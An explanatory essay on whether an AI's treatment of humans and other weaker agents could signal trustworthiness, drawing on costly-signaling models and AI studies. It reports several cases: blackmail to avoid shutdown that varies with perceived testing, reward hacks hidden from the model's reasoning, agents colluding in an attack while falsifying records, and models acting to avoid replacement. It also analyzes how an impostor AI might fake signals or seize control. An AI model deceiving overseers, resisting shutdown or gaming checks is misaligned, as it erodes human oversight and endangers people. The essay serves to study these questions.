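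Some models behave differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional firm and learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it decided that the situation was a test, and in 55.1 percent of those in which it decided that the situation was real.

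Claude Opus 4 refrains from blackmail 93.5 percent of the time when it thinks it is in a test, while a model that would never blackmail anyone refrains 100 percent of the time. Refraining in a perceived test therefore favors the harmless model by a likelihood ratio of 1.07, about the same as for the billionaire's tip. If both models think the situation is real, the ratio is 2.2.

The model judged for itself whether the situation was real, so something else could explain part of the difference. Other researchers have avoided this problem by altering a model's internal representation of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in which doing so changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

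In a transcript from OpenAI, a model that had been told not to write code considered doing so anyway to get a more accurate answer. It noted that there was no penalty and wondered whether anyone could know. Then it realized that a record of the code would be visible, and obeyed. Anyone who saw only the result would have thought the model was obedient.

### When admitting a shortcut is penalized

Developers can read this kind of calculation only as long as models write it down. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally discouraged a model from doing so. Google penalized reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to earn credit for a task, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else, but the penalty was also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Wording about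 such hacks fell by 61 percent, while the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed passage from Google's safety card. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. If the number of hacks rose in the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which the model did not mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it did not mention. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

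Suppose half of a model's solutions are honest, and its reasoning never mentions hacking in those cases. At the start of the run, an observer who saw no mention of hacking could be 90 percent confident that a solution was honest, but by the end only 73 percent. Leaving hacking out of the reasoning takes no effort, and its absence was good evidence of honesty only until the model's score depended on it.

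### Sharing with partners who cannot repay

In the dictator game, one player divides some money with another who has no say. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight language models $10 to divide in ten wordings of the game, ten times each. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. The models' uneven splits tended to favor the other player, and versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money.

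But the $10 was imaginary, and a model could not have spent it anyway. The gifts also varied with details that should not matter to someone who cares about the other player. Gemini was far more generous when the researchers called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people give a smaller one. Several models became more generous when they received the long set of standing instructions that DeepSeek wrote for its chatbot. Claude and DeepSeek's model, though, stayed close to an even split when the sum or the currency changed. Most of the eight models were small and are now well out of date.

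*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the result can be changed even more simply, by describing the model's character in its instructions. The model gave away 49.1 percent on average when described as a generous person and 22.1 percent when described as a selfish one. So an observer who sees only the gift may be learning about the instructions someone gave the model.

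No published experiment seems to test whether models trust someone more after seeing them make a sacrifice to help another. The closest is *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), which uses the trust game to measure how far models repay trust and whether this depends on who is trusting them. It does not vary what anyone gave up beforehand to help a third party. Because models learn from human writing, they might judge as Engeler and Raihani's volunteers did, paying more attention to whether someone helped than to whether they had checked the cost of helping. If so, the models' judgments would be better evidence about human observers than about alien ones.

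### Helping when it takes something away

A language model can lose something it is working for, such as the computing time it needs to finish a task. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines how five recent models treat other AIs in realistic work settings. In one setting, a model has just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. Another AI then arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue. In a second setting, a reviewer has insulted an AI assistant over its work, and the model managing the assistant can comfort it.

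The three models that offered the most comfort were the least willing to share. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted its assistant most often, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Grok 4.3 almost never did, but it was the most willing to give up places in the queue, followed by GPT-5.5. The gap between the most and least willing models was only 17 percentage points, and five models are too few to establish a rule.

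Cassel and colleagues studied Claude more closely. Claude helped another AI more when helping took less away from its own work, as the welfare tradeoff ratio would predict. It also helped more when the other AI expressed more distress or was a larger model. If a superintelligence inherited the preference for larger models, humans would be at a disadvantage.

The models also seemed to respond to what their users cared about. In another setting, a user asked them to design experiments that put a second model in an impossible situation. The models added protections for the second model, such as a way to leave, in 3 percent of cases when the user wanted to measure reward hacking and in 43 percent when the user was simply curious to see it struggle. Across the experiments, they also added protections more often when the user described the work as research on AI welfare. Cassel and colleagues therefore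 claim to measure only apparent concern, which might come from a general aversion to anything that looks like harm.

AIs have also made sacrifices for one another while deceiving the people in charge of them. In 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately on a benchmark coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Suleyman (2026) recounts in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that they built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it and falsified records of their actions. According to an investigation by the research organization METR, which Cassel and colleagues cite, agents joined in because they were inclined to help their peers. Some gave up their own scores to test techniques for the others.

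A score was the only thing these agents could lose in the task, so giving it up was fairly good evidence that they would help one another, but no evidence that they would be honest with anyone else. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case they weren't making a sacrifice.

### Learning to cooperate with equals

Some people worry that training AIs to cooperate with one another will mostly teach them reciprocity, so that they are fair only to those who can be fair in return. Reciprocity fails when the other side can no longer repay or retaliate, which would be humanity's position in relation to a superintelligence. Experiments have not yet shown that training has this effect.

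The model in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) helps to show why this is plausible. It defines trust as a decision to check a partner less often. One strategy in the model cooperates until its partner trusts it, and then cheats. Suppose 45 rounds remain, an honest round earns 1, and a round of cheating earns 1.5 until the partner notices and stops cooperating, after which the cheater earns nothing. Staying honest would earn 45 in total. Cheating would earn about 15 if the partner checks one round in ten, about 55 if the partner checks one round in a hundred, and 67.5 if the partner notices at once but can't do anything about it.

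An AI that had learned only to pursue its own long-run payoff would be honest with the first partner and cheat the other two. It would also be consistently honest with any partner who checked often and could punish it.

But language models learn from human writing before they learn to cooperate with one another, and that writing is full of duties to children, animals and the dead. In the dictator games, most models shared with a player who could do nothing for them. Advocates of the argument propose that the training also include partners who can never reciprocate. That might produce real concern for the weak, but it would also show an indifferent AI how its developers want it to treat them, so good conduct toward the weak in later tests would be weaker evidence of real concern.

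### Storage, a blog and a ban on cruelty

For now, humans are the stronger party. Developers can copy, alter or delete a model, and the model can do little about it. If a company treats its models kindly, present and future models may observe this through their training data. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company's declarations alone can't show ethical intent.

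In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any model it uses heavily within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a model could be run again if its weights are kept. Anthropic calls keeping them a "small and low-cost first step". It also interviews models about their preferences before retiring them, but doesn't promise to act on the answers.

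A rough calculation supports this. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost $480 a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is about one part in 20 million, or a twentieth of Turchin's figure of one millionth. That share is still about 100 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

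An insincere company would probably store the weights too. Anthropic gives reasons unrelated to kindness, including research on old models and users' attachment to them. It also reports that some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to do this. *Model weight preservation* considers the promise a good precedent but doubts that it directly helps the models.

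Keeping the promise could become risky if a model turned out to be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* imagines a model that is good at building biological weapons, and argues that Anthropic should break its promise if someone might steal the model's weights or the model might copy itself out of the company's computers. Keeping the weights anyway would be strong evidence of a company's commitment to its models, but it would also be reckless toward everyone else.

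Running an old model for the public costs much more than storing it, and the cost rises with each model a company keeps running. Anthropic nevertheless kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying customers after retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", and that the company gave it a blog. But many users love Opus 3, so keeping it available was partly good business. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and says that acting on a model's preferences is worthwhile at least when the cost is low.

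Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Business Standard, it covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases, but not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic may lose a few customers, but many companies would be glad to see them go. The exception for research matters more. Cassel and colleagues note that developers rely on confining, monitoring, altering and shutting down AI to keep it safe, and that all of these might harm an AI if it has interests. A ban that restricted these methods would be a much greater sacrifice for Anthropic and stronger evidence of its priorities, but it might also make its models more dangerous.

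### Promises to AIs

Some AI safety researchers want developers to give AIs the things they want when those are cheap to provide, as long as the AIs haven't been caught behaving dangerously. For example, an AI might want a high score on every task, whether or not the score changes the version that people use. The developer could then record a perfect score each time at almost no cost, and the AI would have less reason to seize control of the scoring.

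This works only if the AI believes the developer. Suppose it thinks it has a 60 percent chance of seizing control and getting perfect scores that way, and that it will get nothing if it fails. It does better to cooperate if it is 95 percent sure that the developer will keep giving it perfect scores, but better to rebel if it is only 50 percent sure. If it also secretly has a larger goal, giving it perfect scores may leave it free to concentrate on that goal.

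An insincere company would pay too, because it gets safer work in return. Its motive matters less here than an AI's motive for sparing humans, since the AI being paid needs to know only whether the payments will continue. But a company that pays while it needs an AI's work may stop when it no longer does, like the strategy in Perret and colleagues' model that cooperates until its partner trusts it.

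The AI also has little independent evidence that anyone paid it in the past. Its developers choose its training data, and they sometimes test models by lying to them. Cassel and colleagues asked models to design an experiment that involved making a false promise to another model to find out what it wanted. An AI that knows about such experiments has good reason to treat any offer as another experiment.

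A developer could make its promises to an AI more credible by arranging to lose something if it broke them. For example, it might give money to independent trustees, with instructions that a court would enforce. The AI would still need some way to check that the trustees existed, and it couldn't go to court itself.

Some people would like to make a larger promise to today's AIs, that if humans succeed in making superintelligence safe, the AIs will get some of what they want from the future. This promise is harder to believe than smaller ones because a company gives up nothing by making it today, but might have to give up a great deal to keep it later. A company that had no intention of keeping it could make it just as easily. Critics also worry that people would end up owing the most to the models that were best at arguing that they deserved it.

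### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, thinks companies should not make such gestures. He maintains that AIs are not conscious, do not suffer and have no preferences, and that consciousness very likely requires a living body. He also considers the gestures dangerous, because controlling an AI more capable than humanity would already be extremely hard and might be impossible if its training had led it to believe it had rights. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft won't adopt comparable measures and that Suleyman would oppose them for as long as he has the job.

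Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses uncertainty about its moral status. Suleyman says this is "not evidence of anything", because the training would produce it in any case. In signaling theory's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suleyman is right about that particular statement, but it doesn't follow that Claude has no interests, because a statement that a model would make either way isn't evidence for or against them.

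His warning about control applies more to what companies teach their models than to what they store. Storing two terabytes of data need not teach a model that it has rights, although announcing the policy might. The behavior that Anthropic hopes to reduce, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, doesn't depend on consciousness and is dangerous either way. No one has yet shown whether such gestures make models easier or harder to control.

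If Suleyman is right, the gestures are riskier than they look, but the public bears most of the risk. A company's willingness to take that risk would then be poor evidence of its goodwill toward humans. His refusal also shows why the lack of a gesture can be hard to interpret, since Microsoft might decline because it doesn't care about AIs or because it thinks they have no welfare to care about.

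### Models that developers can still change

Companies' good treatment of AIs is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat humans, though it might affect what some AIs expect of humans. A company that is kind to its models still needs them, and it has customers, competitors, and employees who might tell a journalist if it broke its promises. A superintelligence that spared humans might need nothing from them, and it would have no employees to report broken promises.

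Today's models also behave as they do partly because developers can retrain them. A superintelligence that no one could correct might keep or drop the habits it had learned under correction, and tests on models that people can still retrain can't show which. It would probably also be better at recognizing tests, since this ability seems to grow with model size. A superintelligence could also limit how much of its internal activity researchers saw, which the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* could not do.

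## Which treatment of weaker agents would be a credible signal

A superintelligence that no one could retrain or shut down might still do things that an impostor, meaning an AI that wants to be trusted so that it can cheat, would be unlikely to copy. The table lists six kinds of treatment that might separate the two. A future partner mainly wants to know whether the AI will keep its agreements, but several of these treatments would mostly be evidence of something else.

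| Treatment of weaker agents | Cost to a well-disposed AI | Cost to an impostor | Could an observer see it? | Trait it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large share of all resources | The share, less the value it places on what humans get | The share, unless it can take it back | Yes, but not whether it is permanent | Strong concern for humans |
| Restraint while humans are still dangerous | Perhaps a third of its future | The same, if an attack would have worked | Only through old records | Strong concern, or caution |
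| Kindness that it thinks no one will discover | Often tiny | Often tiny, but with no reward | Mostly by accident | Concern for its own sake |
| Care for many kinds of weak beings | Tiny for some kinds, large for others | The same | By checking a sample | Breadth of concern |
| Helping without working out the payoff | An occasional bad bargain | The chance to pick the best moment to cheat | Hardly | Reliability |
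| Giving up the power to harm | Some loss of safety | Whatever it meant to take by force | Yes, if it can test the arrangement | No plans to attack |

### A share of everything

The simplest way for the AI to make its kindness a credible signal is to give more. In the earlier model, a gift was credible only if it used more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, or more than a hundredth if an impostor could exploit the observer's trust.

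Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest how humans and AIs might divide the future. In one example, humans get 0.01 percent of all resources, and digital minds that can benefit more from resources get the rest. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90 percent as good as getting everything, because AI would make even that small share enormously valuable. They also see a weaker case for giving present-day humanity control of about 10 percent.

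The smaller share, 0.01 percent, would be 400,000 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies, but that is only a tenth of what an AI would have to give up for its gift to be credible. By giving the larger share, 10 percent, it would give up ten times what even a treacherous AI could gain in the model. But few well-disposed AIs would give that much, because the extra galaxies would do little for an AI that cares how well humans live. If 0.01 percent already provides 90 percent of what people want, the next 9.99 percent can add at most the remaining 10 percent.

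A sacrifice is even less informative if the giver doesn't value what it achieves. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A rival that isn't convinced may attack first. Suppose that the United States would lose 5 in such a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 10 by crushing its rivals later. A restrained government would give up as much as 5 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 15, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 10. An aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one would make. A gift to humans avoids this problem only if a well-disposed AI values what humans get from it.

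The gift must also be permanent. Otherwise an impostor could give humans a tenth of all resources, win an observer's trust and then take it all back, losing only the use of those resources in the meantime.

### Restraint while humans are dangerous

Early on, an AI in a race with a rival might lose a third of its future by pausing to protect humans. That loss is more than 300 times what trust was worth in the model, so no AI would pause just to impress an observer it might never meet. But humans can still fight back at that stage, so an AI may leave them alone only because it fears them.

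In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) describes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and can either buy or steal zinc that humans own. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals the zinc and humans respond by limiting its electricity or seizing a bond it has posted for good behavior. If the theft would hurt humans more than punishing the AI would, they will punish it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc.

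Thompson, an economist, then considers humans who are too weak to punish anyone. If several AIs compete for what humans produce, people can move to the one that takes least. If they can't leave, a patient AI will let them keep enough to go on producing. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity may pay in advance for goods that people haven't made yet, because it can't steal what doesn't exist. So if humans produce something an AI wants, it may treat them tolerably well even if it is indifferent to them, and an observer would learn little about its values from that treatment.

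Early restraint is informative only if the AI passed up an attack that would probably have succeeded. Suppose an AI keeps two thirds of its potential resources if it spares humans, gets everything if it attacks and wins, and loses everything if it attacks and fails. An indifferent AI will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is better than two in three. At 60 percent it will wait, as a well-disposed AI would, but at 95 percent only an AI that cared a great deal about humans would hold back. An observer would have to know how the AI rated its chances at the time, and most of the surviving records would be the AI's own.

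The evidence may also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims can change, especially as overwhelming power comes within reach. In their model, a rival that would lose ten times as much from betrayal as from war will attack once it sees more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, similarly compares an AI that has grown into a superintelligence to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four.

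### Kindness that no one was meant to see

Sparing humans is much stronger evidence of concern for them when the AI expects no audience. But an AI can't easily produce this evidence on purpose, because if it arranges for observers to find out, it expects an audience. An AI that keeps records of its private kindness for visitors to read, for example, evidently sees some chance of visitors, and even a tiny chance is enough to make its reputation matter.

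A superintelligence could instead create a copy of itself that believes it is alone, put the copy in charge of simulated humans and show observers what happens. But it could make a thousand copies and show only the kindest, or make a copy that is kinder than itself. The test would be convincing only if the observers made the copy and designed the simulation themselves, as developers do when they test their models.

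Otherwise, observers would have to rely on accidents, such as decisions the AI made before it had thought about observers. Such decisions may be rare, because an AI trained on human writing has probably read Turchin's message or something like it, and so has known from the start that someone might be watching.

### Beings no one is likely to ask about

An observer would most obviously ask how the AI treats humans, because humans made it. The AI may not expect questions about insects, a herd of cattle without a farmer, obsolete AI models or the characters in its own simulations. Treating these well would be closer to private kindness.

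Caring for more kinds of beings doesn't by itself add much evidence. Suppose good treatment of any one kind has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of real kindness. Ten independent pieces of such evidence would have a combined ratio of 2.6, enough to raise an observer's confidence from 50 to 72 percent. But an impostor can adopt one policy that covers all ten kinds, and then good treatment of the other nine adds no evidence beyond the first. If each kind takes less than a billionth of its resources, the impostor can look after thousands of them in case an observer checks.

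Some beings might be so numerous that treating them well would use a lot of the AI's resources. They could include the copies and lesser AIs that run its factories and ships. If these workers had interests of their own, giving each of them one free hour in fifty would use 2 percent of their computing time. If they did nearly all of the AI's work, this loss would be more than even a treacherous AI in the model could gain from being trusted.

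AI observers might care more about those workers than about humans. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if later or extraterrestrial civilizations consist largely of digital minds, they may judge humans by how they treated the forerunners of such minds. Those civilizations might judge a superintelligence the same way. But an impostor could avoid making sacrifices for its workers by building them to want nothing except to work. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a worker's consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

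### Helping without working out the payoff

In Engeler and Raihani's experiments, people who helped without checking the price were slightly more trustworthy than those who checked first. The equivalent for an AI might be a rule against harming weaker agents that it follows without ever calculating what it could gain by breaking it. Such a rule would be close to what a trading partner wants, since the partner worries that the AI will one day find a betrayal it would gain from. An AI that would never take such an opportunity loses little by not looking for one, while an AI that was only pretending to be trustworthy would lose the chance to choose when to betray its partner.

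An observer that couldn't read the AI's records could hardly tell whether it had looked at what it would give up by helping. The AI's past behavior would provide some indirect evidence. If it helped weaker agents 98 percent of the time when it had to give up little and 60 percent of the time when it had to give up a lot, it was evidently considering the sacrifice. An AI that helped just as often regardless of the sacrifice would look more reliable, but a patient impostor could do the same until it had enough to gain by stopping.

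Observers might also fail to consider the past. People place more trust in those who punish a cheat, and *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this with agents built from language models. The agents trusted everyone equally unless the researchers prompted them to think about what their partner had done before.

### Giving up the power to harm

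An AI could also make betrayal impossible, or ruinous to itself. It might give others a switch that disables its weapons, give humans a veto over its use of force, or put resources where it can't reclaim them. A numerical example shows how this differs from a large gift.

Each unit here is a thousandth of the AI's resources. As before, the AI sees a 1 percent chance of ever meeting an observer, so honest trade has an expected value of 1 unit and betraying the observer has an expected value of 10. Suppose that an impostor, unlike a well-disposed AI, also expects to take 4 units from weaker agents by force, whether or not anyone trusts it.

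Either AI can win trust by giving humans 12 or by handing over control of its weapons. The well-disposed AI values what humans would get from the gift at 6. Handing over control carries an expected loss of 0.2 for either AI, because there is a one in 5,000 chance that someone will misuse the controls and the AI will lose everything.

| What the AI does | Well-disposed AI | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
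| Neither, so observers distrust it | 0 | 4 |
| Gives humans 12, and observers trust it | 1 + 6 − 12 = −5 | 4 + 10 − 12 = 2 |
| Hands over control of its weapons, and observers trust it | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The well-disposed AI hands over control because this leaves it 0.8 better off. The impostor keeps its weapons because it can take 4 by force and would get only 0.8 from honest trade, so observers can tell the two apart. The impostor would not make the gift either, but the well-disposed AI would make it only if it valued what humans got at more than 11.

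The gift takes 12 from either AI, whereas handing over control takes 0.2 from the well-disposed AI and 4.2 from the impostor, because it mainly prevents things that the well-disposed AI never meant to do. Neither AI has to waste anything or give away a galaxy. This fits the general proof by Számadó and colleagues that an honest sender may give up little or nothing, as long as a cheat would lose by sending the same signal.

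The result depends on how much the impostor could take by force. If it could take only 0.5, it would also hand over its weapons and settle for honest trade. Observers would then learn nothing about its character, but they would have less need to because it could no longer attack them. The basic model in Patell and Guest's paper gives the same result. If the penalty for exploiting an advantage is larger than the gain, aggressive and restrained governments both accept the penalty, and neither exploits its advantage. An aggressive government refuses only if it would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused.

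The controls must also be safe. If the chance of a disastrous mistake were more than one in 1,000, the risk of handing over the controls would outweigh the benefits of honest trade, and even a well-disposed AI would keep its weapons.

People seem to find a recoverable deposit convincing even when it is small. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked 1,707 American adults to rate from 0 to 6 how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war. The average was 2.99 when the country had paid a small sum it could never recover and 3.42 when it had paid nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. When the country would get the small sum back by carrying out the threat, the average rose from 3.11 to 4.04. A large deposit raised it to 4.95. The study tested only threats, so the result may not apply to promises of restraint.

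Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. But a loss that would be large today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also be able to take the chips back by force. Another possibility is weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up most of the arsenal, and rivals would need to know that no one was secretly building ordinary ones.

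Humans would be poor guardians of anything a superintelligence handed over as a guarantee of its good behavior. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They expect that people would soon be running the city in practice. Giving humans a veto that the AI could ignore at any time would require it to give up almost nothing, so it would be another cheap kindness. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* adds that an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards for humans is also clever enough to make them easy to bypass. A convincing veto would need someone stronger to enforce it, such as a rival AI.

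The veto would also have to cover the AI's use of force everywhere. If humans could veto only what it did on Earth, it would still be free to attack everyone else. The wider veto would protect the observer too, just as Gorbachev's troop cuts reassured the West by making an attack harder, whatever he intended.

### Reading each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might not need signals like these, because they could inspect each other's minds. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Their institute studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. It designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if written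 in different programming languages.

An AI that had killed its makers could still pass an inspection of its code. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if two AIs couldn't read each other's code, they might build a third AI that both trusted and gradually hand power to it. In either case, keeping humans alive would not improve an AI's reputation.

Defenders of the reputation argument reply that an AI takes a serious risk by letting a stranger inspect its mind when neither knows which is stronger. The stranger may find weaknesses to exploit while hiding its own intentions. States face a similar problem with weapons inspections. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

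In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their argument to agreements about AI. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Daley expects better AI to make such disputes harder to settle in one respect, because a system that can detect cheating can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A superintelligence might learn a great deal from even a brief look at another's code.

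There may be ways to reveal less. Bostrom and Shulman describe an AI inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether it has found a violation and then discards its memory of everything else. They also consider an AI that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty. Because the more capable rival might hide a flaw in it, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable one could design it and the other could check it. But two AIs that had just met might not know which was less capable. Each would also have to verify that the code it was shown was what controlled the other's weapons.

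Instead of a costly signal, two AIs could use evidence that they think alike, which would take fewer resources to provide. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models can become more cooperative when they receive signals of how similar they are. It warns that someone could fake these signals to manipulate the models, and that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties.

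Signals still have a role when two AIs think it is too dangerous to let each other inspect their minds, but sparing humanity is not a good one. The AIs could exchange deposits or begin with small trades, and they would learn more from either than from one of them having left humans some sunlight.

### Signals that work without helping humans

All six kinds of treatment would fail as signals if the AI could fake them. It could replace humans with convincing actors, or alter them so that they said they were happy whatever happened. It could give a tenth of its galaxies to puppets, or give someone a switch that wasn't connected to anything. If faking a treatment took fewer resources than providing it and observers couldn't tell the difference, impostors would fake whatever treatment observers rewarded, and observers would learn to ignore that treatment.

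Real generosity might also be a poor guide to how well people live. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, humans could have most of what they want with 0.01 percent of all resources. A credible gift would have to be at least ten times as large, so most of it would serve mainly to impress observers. The AI would have reason to spend it on things visible from far away, such as thousands of brightly lit planets. Someone living on one of them might prefer better medicine, more privacy or a say in how the planet was run.

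The AI might also restrict people's choices to protect its evidence. If humans decided to have few children, or changed themselves until they no longer looked human, a visitor might suspect that the AI had harmed them. The AI could forbid both to avoid that suspicion. Observers worried that the good treatment was faked might want to inspect people's homes or even their minds, and this intrusion could make the treatment worse.

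Giving humans real power over the AI would be much closer to what many of them want, although they might misuse it. But observers would be just as reassured if another powerful AI held the controls. The first AI could also keep its weapons until it met an observer, when trade would be a real prospect instead of a 1 percent chance, and hand the controls to that observer. Humans would have no protection from the AI until then, and perhaps none afterward if the controls prevented only attacks on the observer.
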